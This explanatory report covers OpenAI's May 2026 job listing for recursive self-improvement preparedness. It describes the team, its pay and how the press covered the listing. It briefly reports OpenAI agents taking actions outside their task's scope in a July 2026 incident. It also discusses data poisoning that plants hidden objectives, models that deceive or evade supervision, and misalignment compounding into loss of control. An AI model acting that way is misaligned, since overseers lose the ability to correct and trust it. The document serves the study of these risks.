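# OpenAI's May 2026 job listing for a researcher on the risks of recursive self-improvement

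## What was the job, and what is recursive self-improvement?

In May 2026 OpenAI advertised for a researcher to help it prepare for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops better AI with little or no human involvement. The job was in San Francisco and paid $295,000 to $445,000 a year. It was on the Preparedness team, which assesses the most severe dangers OpenAI's models could pose. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed it as "Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness". Business Insider was the first to report the listing, and the Indian newspaper Mint credited it in its own story. According to the news site NE Herald, job aggregators showed that the listing had gone live earlier that month.

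### Where the idea comes from

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces this line of thought to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

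He was broadly in favour of it, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a passage quoted in a book extract on the reading service Bookmate, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. OpenAI's job listing, sixty years later, was about that condition.

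The phrase "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, came into use later. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. Yudkowsky also wrote about a "seed AI", a program able to modify its own architecture, and the word "self" still suggests something like that. AI companies now mostly mean a different process, in which the "self" is a series of models. A company trains each new model, and the previous one helps by doing research and engineering for the training.

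Companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) applies. Some count any contribution from AI to improving a model, while others reserve the term for AI that works entirely on its own, according to an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). OpenAI used the broad sense in its November 2026 progress report, *Research acceleration*, which defined RSI as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that standard RSI has been under way for years, since programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more careful in June 2025, when he called researchers' use of AI tools "a larval version" of RSI (Fortune, 2025).

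*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, uses "recursive self-improvement" in the narrow sense of a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that no such system existed yet and that none was inevitable. The narrow sense is more useful because another term, AI R&D automation, already covers the rest. That term means the share of AI development work that AI itself does, from a little help up to all of it.

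OpenAI wants that share to grow. Another of its job listings, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, is for a team named Recursive Self-Improvement, which builds systems to speed up the company's research and eventually conduct it. The May listing sought someone to prepare for the RSI that this team is working to bring about.

### Assisting researchers and replacing them

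Anthropic compares partial automation to a career. A new employee gets a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, the employee gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lagged far behind them in choosing goals.

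OpenAI makes a similar distinction between an "automated research intern" and an automated AI researcher. The intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had achieved this, but that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its next target, for March 2028, is the automated AI researcher.

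One experiment shows how much work AI can do between those human decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A research question with a ready-made score is also much easier to hand over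 to AI than most.

Humans still judge which problems are worth attacking. Anthropic itself raised the objection that this may be the part that matters, and that without such judgment Claude is only a capable assistant. It answered that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Mostly someone scales a system up, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again, and models are already good at that. Even if models never learn to choose problems well, each researcher could steer far more work than before.

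Anthropic also notes that Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits that second argument. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For example, if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the whole process would run only ten times faster, because people would still take as long as before to do the remaining 10%. Anthropic has seen this effect itself, because the people reviewing code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. Full automation removes this particular limit, which is why the step from 90% to 100% could matter more than the step from 50% to 90%.

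Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event, that it has in some sense begun, and that nearly all of it will happen out of public view.

### How the feedback loop works

The loop starts with a model that is good at programming and running experiments. Its developers use it for their own research. OpenAI says this work involves designing improvements, writing tests to judge them, building the infrastructure to try them at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merging successful ideas into a main training run. Many copies of the model can work at once, each faster than a person, so the company tries more ideas in the same time and finds more that succeed. It uses those ideas to train the next model. If that model is better at AI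 research than the last one, the next round takes less time.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development, with people still involved. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the assessment's central step.

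Good showed that a better designer could design a better machine, but not that the next improvement would be as easy to find as the last. His argument therefore does not settle whether the gains from such a loop would grow without limit. If an improvement of one unit speeds up research enough to produce *r* further units that would not otherwise have come, those produce *r*² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … . When *r* is below 1, the total approaches 1 / (1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, for instance, each round adds half as much as the one before, and the total approaches twice the original gain. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

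In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the real loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Computing power also limits the pace. Anthropic expects that once people leave the loop, the pace will depend on how much computing power is available and how fast AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

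OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results led him to strongly expect that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI. That is compatible with Naam's estimate, because progress can stay very fast without exploding. The safety problem exists even without an explosion.

### Why the loop is a safety question

Developers learn what a model can do and how it behaves largely by testing it. Pachocki acknowledges that the field has no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, so OpenAI has to check its methods by experiment. Running experiments and fixing the problems they reveal both take time. If new models come faster and testing does not speed up to match, a company must either hold a model back or use one it does not yet understand. Withholding the model from the public would not be enough, because a model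 that does research is already working on its successor inside the company.

The fault developers most need to catch is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims they did not intend. It differs from incompetence, where a model attempts the right thing and fails, and from misuse, where a person directs a model to do harm. Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment that developers want. Goal alignment means the model tries to accomplish the task in front of it. Value alignment means it holds to sound principles when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unlike anything in its training.

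A model can have the first without the second. Pachocki's example is a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but they took other actions that were outside the scope of their task and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People still have control over a misaligned model if they can detect the problem, shut the model down and retrain it. Recursive self-improvement could turn misalignment into loss of control. Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. No one has observed this across generations of models, and Anthropic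 presents it as one of several possibilities.

The same automation might also improve safety, because an AI that can do research can do safety research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building such an AI. For that to work, safety would have to improve at least as fast as capability, and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it could not assume this would happen. OpenAI also admitted that it had not yet found a safe route to full RSI in which the models stay aligned. Pachocki added that reading the models' written reasoning, OpenAI's main method of monitoring them, was becoming less reliable.

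### The Preparedness team

In October 2023, OpenAI set up the team that later placed the advertisement. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI's announcement of the team, named Aleksander Mądry as its head. Das (2023) introduced him in *AI’s DEFCON Team* as director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning. The team was to test OpenAI's most advanced models and forecast the abilities of later ones. It was also to protect against catastrophe in four areas, which did not include self-improvement as a separate area: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI that copies itself and adapts without human help.

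The team also had to write a policy, the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's public set of rules for deciding when a model's abilities have become dangerous enough to require special safeguards. OpenAI published the first version on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a revision in which a model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under this revision, including AI self-improvement.

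In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning, without a public announcement, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. By April 2025 Candela had left the role too. The newsletter Obsolete found a LinkedIn post in which he wrote that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a committee of staff, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over governance.

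In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness. Fortune (2025) reported that the problems he listed included how to "gain confidence in the safety of running systems that can self-improve". In February 2026 he filled the post with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* describes the job broadly as developing and releasing increasingly powerful systems safely and preparing for the risks they bring. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Scandinaro wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of having little time.

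He had been in the job for about three months when the listing drew attention, and OpenAI broke up the team about two months later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI's advertisement, which a job board also carried as *Researcher, Loss of Control*, listed three duties for the team: to monitor and predict what the most advanced models can do; to keep safeguards and security adequate to the threats ahead; and to maintain the Preparedness Framework and work with other staff to meet its targets.

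## What did the listing ask for, and what did it pay?

After describing the Preparedness team, OpenAI wrote that it wanted "strong technical executors to support preparations for recursive self-improvement". Because the work involved reasoning about problems that "might exist in the future, but might not exist now", it was looking for people who were "tasteful and strategic". The plural "executors" suggests that it hoped to hire more than one person.

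OpenAI had described the team slightly differently in January. Its general listing for the team, *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), gave catastrophic misuse risks as the dangers to watch for. In May, OpenAI wrote of "AI threats to global security" and included alignment tools alongside misuse safeguards. The change suits a job concerned with models that go wrong without anyone misusing them.

### The five focus areas

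OpenAI called its five areas of research "potential" ones, and nothing in the text suggests that one person would cover them all.

AI R&D risk measurement means tracking how close OpenAI has come to automating the work of its own technical staff. OpenAI proposed combining several imperfect measures into one trend line. Its examples were staff surveys, what it spends running models to write its own code, and the models' coding time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. OpenAI would use the trend to decide how much to invest in alignment and security in the near term.

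Recruits to the OpenAI team that builds self-improving systems have an overlapping task, which is to create "metrics and economic models" of how recursive self-improvement is affecting research productivity, model capabilities and the safety of internal deployments. The two teams could in principle check each other's figures, though OpenAI mentioned no such arrangement in either listing.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. OpenAI was concerned about attackers using it to give a model a hidden objective, which the model acts on but does not reveal in ordinary use. The researcher would build defences to reduce this risk. This is the only area for which OpenAI mentioned attackers.

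Model behavior science covers experiments on how far models are misaligned in ways that cause trouble, and on whether their "safety-relevant capabilities lag behind dangerous capabilities". OpenAI defined neither kind of capability, but an example of such a lag might be a model that learns to break into computer systems before it learns to spot sabotage in another model's code. A company that relied on this model to check its successors would face the risk of hacking before the model could spot sabotage in their code.

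For model transparency, OpenAI wanted tools that interpret a model's reasoning from its activations, the numbers computed inside the model as it processes text. Such tools could supplement reading models' written reasoning, which Pachocki considers increasingly unreliable. Activations are much harder to read than sentences, but they are part of everything the model computes, including steps it may leave out of its written reasoning.

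Coordination and verification is the most speculative area. The researcher would prototype technical ways to check compliance with "potential future AI safety agreements". OpenAI did not say who might sign one or what they would promise. If companies agreed to limit the size of their training runs, for example, each would want to check the others' runs without exposing its own secrets.

Only the measurement work is specific to recursive self-improvement. A company would want the other four for any powerful model, and OpenAI did not explain why it grouped them under this heading. One likely reason is that faster development would leave less time for testing.

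### The duties

The researcher would start by considering what problems OpenAI might face, turn a broad aim into a specific project, build a rough version quickly and then improve it. In OpenAI's example, the researcher might turn the aim "prepare for future security threats" into the project "implement monitors for data poisoning". OpenAI wanted recruits to prioritize whatever was most useful to start immediately.

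The researcher would also have to "secure buy-in" from other staff when necessary, which suggests that the researcher would have little power to impose safeguards on other teams. The job might involve managing people, because OpenAI thought it "might need to rapidly scale" the work.

The May job offered more independence than "Researcher, Loss of Control", a role OpenAI had advertised on 13 March 2026. The researcher in the March role would help build safeguards against models that deceive people or evade supervision, "under the guidance of senior technical and risk leadership". For that role, OpenAI wanted experience with deep learning, skill with programming frameworks such as PyTorch, and familiarity with methods for training large language models.

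In May it dropped all of those requirements. It asked for "an exceptional technical executor" but specified no degree, programming language or years of experience, and it treated earlier work in machine learning, alignment or verification as a bonus. OpenAI set narrower criteria for other jobs on the team. For *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, it looks for two or more years in AI safety, four or more in research engineering, and a PhD or other degree in a related field.

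### What "tasteful" means

Because the listing had so few formal requirements, being "tasteful" was an important criterion, and the press also noticed the word. Further down, OpenAI explained that it wanted people with "strong strategic and research taste", meaning they could "prioritize effectively in domains with weak feedback loops". Among researchers, taste is a sense of which problems deserve attention and which approaches are likely to work.

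A feedback loop here means that the result of one decision informs the next. The loop is strong when results come quickly and are easy to interpret, and weak when they come late, are hard to interpret or never come. A programmer who changes a line of code can run a test and know within seconds whether the change worked. After a hundred rounds, even someone who guesses badly may have a working program.

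Preparing for recursive self-improvement has all of these problems. Suppose a researcher spends a year building monitors for data poisoning. The monitors will find nothing if nobody attacks, or if somebody attacks in a way they cannot detect. The researcher can plant poisoned data as a test, but only of kinds the researcher has thought of. The researcher may learn whether poisoning was the right problem to work on only when models are already building their successors, and by then it may be too late to change course. Because results do so little to correct a bad choice of problem, the initial choice matters a great deal.

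Weak feedback also makes taste hard to recognise in an applicant, because few people have a record of such choices whose results are already known.

Choosing problems is also where Anthropic's models still lagged, and OpenAI is trying to make its own models better at it. OpenAI wants recruits to its Recursive Self-Improvement team to design evaluations of "research judgment", which it was also seeking in applicants for the risk research job, and to train models in the abilities they lack.

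### How the text survives, and when OpenAI posted it

The surviving copies of the May text are on job boards, which reproduce advertisements from company websites. The fullest copy was online on 15 July 2026 under the March title, "Researcher, Loss of Control", but it very probably has the words that reporters read in May. NE Herald, relaying Business Insider's report on the May listing, quoted the same line about technical executors. A summary on the board ScoutJobs, under the May title "Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness", has the same five focus areas and mentions the "scrappy prototypes" that OpenAI wanted recruits to build.

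The dates on job boards are easy to misread. ScoutJobs displayed "Posted 21 hours ago" on 7 June, and the July copy was labelled "2d ago". Both labels imply a posting date after Business Insider had reported the listing. Boards presumably reset the label when they copy a listing again or when the employer reposts it. The date of a saved copy shows only that the text existed by then.

The best evidence for when OpenAI changed the listing is Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness*, which was marked as new on 12 May 2026. Its AI-generated summary mentions four of the five focus areas, all but coordination and verification. On 7 May, another board was still showing OpenAI's March text. OpenAI probably made the change between those two dates, though it could have been slightly earlier, because a board can keep showing an old version. Either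 way, the dates fit NE Herald's statement that the listing went live earlier in May.

OpenAI seems to have rewritten an open vacancy rather than created a new one, which would explain why the May text appeared under the March title. A June copy of OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* on the job board Built In San Francisco had a later version of the text, but its web address still contained the words "loss control" and its automatic summary still described the March job. If so, OpenAI kept the team, the city and the salary and changed the work.

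### Salary, equity and the law

The base salary was $295,000 to $445,000, and OpenAI offered equity and performance bonuses on top. *OpenAI Is Paying $445,000 for Researcher Role to Study Self-Improving AI*, by The Bridge Chronicle, therefore wrongly gave $445,000 as the maximum "total compensation". OpenAI's March listing for the team lists the rest of the package, which includes up to 24 weeks of paid leave for a parent who gives birth.

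The equity could be worth more than the salary. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees. That is more than three times the top of the salary range. A new safety researcher might receive much less, since a few very large awards can greatly raise an average. But even with a tenth of the average award, someone hired at the bottom of the range would receive a total of $445,000 in a year.

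California law required OpenAI to publish a pay range because the company had thousands of employees and the job was in San Francisco. An employer with 15 or more employees must include the pay scale in any job posting, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Equal Pay Act and Pay Transparency Law*. The state's Labor Commissioner applies this rule to any job that someone might do in California, in person or remotely. An employer that pays a third party to advertise the job must supply the range, and the third party must include it in the posting.

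The law also doesn't require employers to disclose bonuses, shares or benefits, so the published figure covered only part of the pay. GovBuddy's *SB 642* (2025) reproduces an amendment, signed in October 2025, that defines a pay scale as a "good faith estimate" of the salary the employer reasonably expects to pay "upon hire". By that definition, $445,000 was the highest starting salary OpenAI expected to pay. The penalties are small for a company of its size, at $100 to $10,000 per violation, and a first offender pays nothing if it corrects all its open postings.

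### Was the pay unusual?

*OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, an IBTimes UK article, called the range "senior machine-learning engineer money" and took it as a sign of how seriously OpenAI regarded the risk. The description is fair, but if the salary were also a sign of special concern, this job should have paid more than similar jobs unrelated to recursive self-improvement.

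OpenAI advertised several of those. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) was for a separate team that builds systems to monitor and restrain models as they act. *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) was a security post in the same department as Preparedness. Altman advertised the *Head of Preparedness* job in December 2025.

Anthropic and Google were hiring for similar work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* covers experiments on how misalignment arises and how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Google's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) covers detecting misaligned agents and limiting the harm they do.

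| Job | Employer | Date | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness | OpenAI | New in May 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Researcher, Loss of Control | OpenAI | Posted March 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Research and engineering staff, Recursive Self-Improvement team | OpenAI | Online August 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations | OpenAI | Online August 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
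| Researcher, Preparedness | OpenAI | Posted January 2026 | $310,000–$460,000 |
| Researcher, Alignment Oversight | OpenAI | Posted May 2026 | $250,000–$445,000 |
| Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents | OpenAI | Posted May 2026 | $293,000–$405,000 |
| Head of Preparedness | OpenAI | Advertised December 2025 | $555,000 |
| Alignment science researcher | Anthropic | Online March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
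| Loss-of-control researcher, DeepMind | Google | Posted June 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 |

OpenAI offered the same range in March, before it rewrote the listing around recursive self-improvement. It also offered that range to the people who build self-improving systems. The range for a general researcher on the Preparedness team was $15,000 higher at both ends. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* was still online in June with that higher range, so the difference was not simply due to a fall in pay since January. The alignment oversight job had the same maximum but started $45,000 lower.

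The head of the team was to earn about a quarter more than the top of the May salary range. In *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, Rogelberg (2025) reported Altman's warning that it would be "a stressful job" and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". Altman's post about that job also covered cybersecurity and biological risks, so we can infer little about recursive self-improvement in particular from the higher salary.

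Comparisons between companies are less exact. Anthropic's range was $55,000 higher than OpenAI's at both ends. Google's top salary plus its 15% target bonus came to about $291,000, just short of OpenAI's minimum, but Google asked for only two years of engineering experience, so it may have wanted someone more junior. All three companies also offered equity of undisclosed value, which could change how they rank.

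On this evidence, OpenAI was paying its ordinary rate for technical staff of this kind. It may still have been concerned about the risks, because many companies set salaries by grade and offer the same range for urgent and routine jobs. Its concern might show instead in the size of the share awards or the number of people hired, but OpenAI published neither. A later version of the *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* listing offered more, $380,000 to $500,000, but so did the listing for *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, a post on the same team.

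## How did the press report the listing, and how accurate was it?

Nearly every news story about the job goes back to one article in Business Insider. The stories were generally right about the research tasks but less reliable about the purpose of the work, what "tasteful" meant, and whether anyone had hired someone to work on this risk before.

### The Business Insider report

Business Insider published an article about the job listing between Friday 22 May and Sunday 24 May 2026. Its headline began "OpenAI will pay up to $445,000 for a researcher who can prepare" and ended with a world "where AI trains itself". The dates are inferred from the article's inclusion of a comment that Elizabeth Barnes, METR's chief executive, had made "on Friday", and from Indian outlets repeating the story by that Sunday. The listing had been public for at least ten days by then.

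Mint's *OpenAI will pay ₹3.7 crore to worry about a problem that may* and *OpenAI is looking for a researcher with a salary of $445,000*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, retell Business Insider's story and preserve most of its content. Both give the salary range, the line about problems that "might not exist now", and four tasks the researcher could take on: defending models against data poisoning, building tools to interpret their reasoning, running safety experiments on them, and tracking how far AI was automating the work of OpenAI's technical staff. Both also mention jobs on cybersecurity testing, biological and chemical risks, and threats from AI agents, so Business Insider had evidently looked at the team's other vacancies too. dev.ua adds that it is easy to imagine a "sci-fi dystopia" in which models' abilities race out of control, but OpenAI's listing contains no such language.

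Business Insider must have worked from the listing itself, since the lines Mint quotes from its report match the surviving text word for word. Neither retelling contains a comment from OpenAI about the job. If OpenAI had given Business Insider one, at least one of the many outlets that copied the story would probably have repeated it.

### How the story spread

Within three days the story had reached readers in India, Ukraine, Moldova and Britain. Most outlets credited Business Insider, including the Indian broadcasters NDTV and NewsX on 24 May. Kashmir Reader's *Why OpenAI is paying $445,000 for a ‘tasteful and strategic’ AI safety* (2026) and Point.md's Russian-language *OpenAI предложила до $445 тыс. исследователю рисков самосовершенствования ИИ* also credited it on 25 May.

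Other outlets gave vaguer or less direct sources. The Pioneer's *OpenAI offers up to $445,000 salary for AI safety research role* (2026) credits only "reports". Business Standard cited Mint for a finding by METR. Mint had correctly written that the *length* of the tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Business Standard and NDTV both wrote that the tasks' *complexity* was doubling, but METR does not measure complexity.

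Some outlets shared wording as well as a source. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI posts job listing for researcher to study risks of AI systems* (2026), a newsletter item for online sellers, defines recursive self-improvement in the same words as Mint, and both probably took them from Business Insider. Kashmir Reader, which credited its text to "Agencies", called the salary "senior ML engineer money" on 25 May. IBTimes UK printed nearly the same sentence a day later, with "ML" spelled out. Narayan's *OpenAI’s $445,000 safety role to deal with self-improving AI* (2026), written for the Indian human resources site HR Katha, credits Business Insider, but much of its wording is close to NDTV's.

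The Bridge Chronicle is the outlet most likely to have read the listing itself. It mentioned experiments "to understand the extent to which" models may be misaligned, and dangerous capabilities arriving before the matching safety measures. Both details are in OpenAI's text but not in Mint's or dev.ua's coverage. Point.md said the new employee would make decisions under great uncertainty and work with different teams, which loosely matches duties the other outlets left out. Its writer, or someone whose work the writer used, may also have seen the full text.

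No outlet in the table below quoted anyone at OpenAI about the vacancy, or an outside expert on whether the job made sense. Their quotations from Altman and other AI leaders came from earlier posts, speeches and interviews. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI is recruiting high-salary security experts to address the risk of AI* (2026), also in the table, is a short newswire item in awkward English that had probably been translated at least once.

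| Date (May 2026) | Outlet | Country or type | Source credited | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Mint | India | Business Insider | A job to "stop AI from building itself" |
| 24 | NDTV | India | Business Insider | What happens if AI makes itself smarter |
| 24 | NewsX | India | Business Insider | Safety as a new priority in the AI race |
| 24 | The Pioneer | India | Unnamed "reports" | The salary and the odd requirement |
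| 24 | The Bridge Chronicle | India | None | Office politics behind "tasteful" |
| 24 | Shopifreaks | E-commerce newsletter | None | Short summary of the job |
| 25 | Kashmir Reader | India | Business Insider | Why OpenAI wanted someone "tasteful" |
| 25 | dev.ua | Ukraine | Business Insider | Close paraphrase of the original report |
| 25 | Point.md | Moldova | Business Insider | Growing demand for AI risk specialists |
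| 26 | IBTimes UK | Britain | Business Insider, The Bridge Chronicle | OpenAI's planned share sale |
| 26 | GMT8 Press | Newswire | None | OpenAI preparing for the risks of its own goal |
| 26 | Business Standard | India | Mint | Development outrunning supervision |
| 26 | Narayan, HR Katha | India | Business Insider | Recruitment and pay |

### Was the job to stop AI improving itself?

Mint's headline described the job as "Stop AI from building itself", and NewsX's web address contains a similar phrase. But OpenAI wanted people to "support preparations for recursive self-improvement" and reduce its risks. None of the five focus areas involved halting the process. The closest was checking compliance with safety agreements, since companies could in theory agree to limit automated research.

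Mint reported that OpenAI had publicly set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher, but a reader who saw only the headline might have concluded that the company opposed self-improving AI. The body of the article is among the best accounts of the job. It quotes carefully and clearly credits Business Insider. Someone other than the reporter often writes the headline, which may explain the mismatch.

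The Bridge Chronicle made the same mistake in its text. It wrote that OpenAI was treating recursive self-improvement as a risk to study and control "rather than a capability goal", one paragraph after mentioning Altman's automated researcher. It also defined the term as AI systems improving themselves after training, which is closer to continual learning, where a single deployed model keeps learning from use. OpenAI was mainly concerned with models that help build their successors. GMT8 Press, whose text was the most garbled of all, correctly opened by saying that OpenAI aimed to develop AI that can improve itself and was preparing for the risks.

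In a smaller distortion, IBTimes UK wrote that the researcher would consider "risks that do not exist yet". OpenAI had written that the problems "might not exist now", which means some may already exist. The IBTimes UK wording is wrong for at least part of the job, because attackers can already tamper with training data and OpenAI was already using AI to write its code.

Business Standard explained the underlying worry most clearly. It wrote that AI might improve faster than people could evaluate and supervise it, and dismissed the idea that AI would suddenly become uncontrollable. Its explanation is close to OpenAI's own reasoning, though the article did not quote the listing.

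### The pay

Like The Bridge Chronicle, NewsX and GMT8 Press mistook the salary range for total pay, which also included equity and bonuses. NewsX reported "total compensation between $295,000 and $445,000", and GMT8 Press called the range total annual compensation. Mint, Shopifreaks and dev.ua correctly described the range as salary but didn't mention the equity.

The press's conversions of the salary into other currencies were rough, but the errors were too small to mislead anyone much. Mint gave the range as ₹2.5 crore to ₹3.7 crore (a crore is ten million), which implies a rate of about 83 or 84 rupees to the dollar. IBTimes UK gave £233,000 to £352,000, which implies about $1.26 to the pound. Both rates look out of date. By December 2025 a dollar bought about 90 rupees and a pound about $1.34, and at those rates the top salary came to ₹4 crore or £332,000. Unless exchange rates had moved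 back sharply by May, Mint understated the salary by about 8% and IBTimes UK overstated it by about 6%. GMT8 Press gave €250,000 to €380,000, or about $1.17 to the euro, which was close to the December rate.

IBTimes UK's comparison with other employers was worse. It predicted that the "pay packet will put pressure on competitors", citing an Anthropic safety fellowship that paid $3,850 a week. That is about $200,000 over a full year, less than half of OpenAI's maximum. But fellowships are temporary and often for people entering a field, while the OpenAI job was permanent. Anthropic was offering its permanent alignment researchers a higher base salary than OpenAI was, so any pressure to raise base salaries was on OpenAI. The Bridge Chronicle also suggested that Anthropic might have to pay more.

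Kashmir Reader, like IBTimes UK, treated OpenAI's ordinary rate of pay as a sign of how seriously the company took the hire. The paper also referred to "a single researcher", although OpenAI had asked for "executors" in the plural.

### Had the industry "never staffed for" this risk?

IBTimes UK wrote that the AI industry had debated recursive self-improvement for years "but never staffed for" it. OpenAI's own recruitment contradicts this, because in March the company advertised a loss-of-control job that dealt with some of the main dangers self-improvement could make worse, such as models that pursue hidden goals.

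Altman's search for a head of preparedness in December 2025 is further evidence, because that job also covered self-improving systems. The press noticed this at the time, and SmarterX titled its article about the vacancy *OpenAI Seeks Expert to Manage Growing Risk of Self-Improving AI*. The job was much broader than the May 2026 one, though, and Fortune introduced it as a post for reducing harms such as those to users' mental health.

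IBTimes UK also called recursive self-improvement the "newest addition" to the Preparedness team's work. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covered it, so the team had been responsible for the subject for more than a year.

The press could reasonably have made the more modest claim that the May listing was unusual because it had recursive self-improvement in its title and was organised around it. This change of emphasis may be important, but people at OpenAI and elsewhere were already working on the problem.

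IBTimes UK also wrongly reported in its background material that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, spoke of the "foothills of the singularity" at Stanford on 22 May. According to Tom's Hardware, he made the remark while closing Google I/O, the company's developer conference. GMT8 Press dropped the word "foothills", so Hassabis appeared to say that humanity had already reached the singularity.

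### What happened to "tasteful"

No outlet quoted OpenAI's own explanation of the word, which was about choosing good problems when feedback is weak, and several supplied their own.

The Bridge Chronicle wrote that the phrase "has been interpreted as a signal" that OpenAI wanted someone able to handle internal politics around a subject that might attract regulators or bad press, but it did not say who had interpreted it that way. Two days later, IBTimes UK repeated the idea, credited it to The Bridge Chronicle, and argued that a researcher who overstated the risk could also alarm investors months before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

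OpenAI tied "tasteful and strategic" directly to reasoning about future problems, in a sentence that most of the outlets quoted. It listed persuasion as a separate duty and did not mention investors, regulators or the press. The political reading still has some support, because OpenAI wanted the researcher to "secure buy-in from other staff", and anyone who brings unwelcome findings to a company preparing to sell shares needs some skill in presenting them.

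Kashmir Reader got the meaning right from that sentence alone. It explained that the researcher would be modelling risks that had not yet appeared, "so judgement counts as much as code". NewsX came close with "technical judgement", which it credited to Business Insider, but it also added regulation and public opinion.

Translation caused other changes. Point.md put the Russian for "tactfulness and strategic thinking" in quotation marks, as though OpenAI had asked for tact. GMT8 Press gave the quality as a "cautious and strategic mindset". The English text of dev.ua has "high technological taste", which adds a word but keeps the sense. Both dev.ua and GMT8 Press also say the job is for a "security" researcher. This is an easy mistake because Ukrainian and Chinese each use one word for both safety and security (*безпека* and *安全*).

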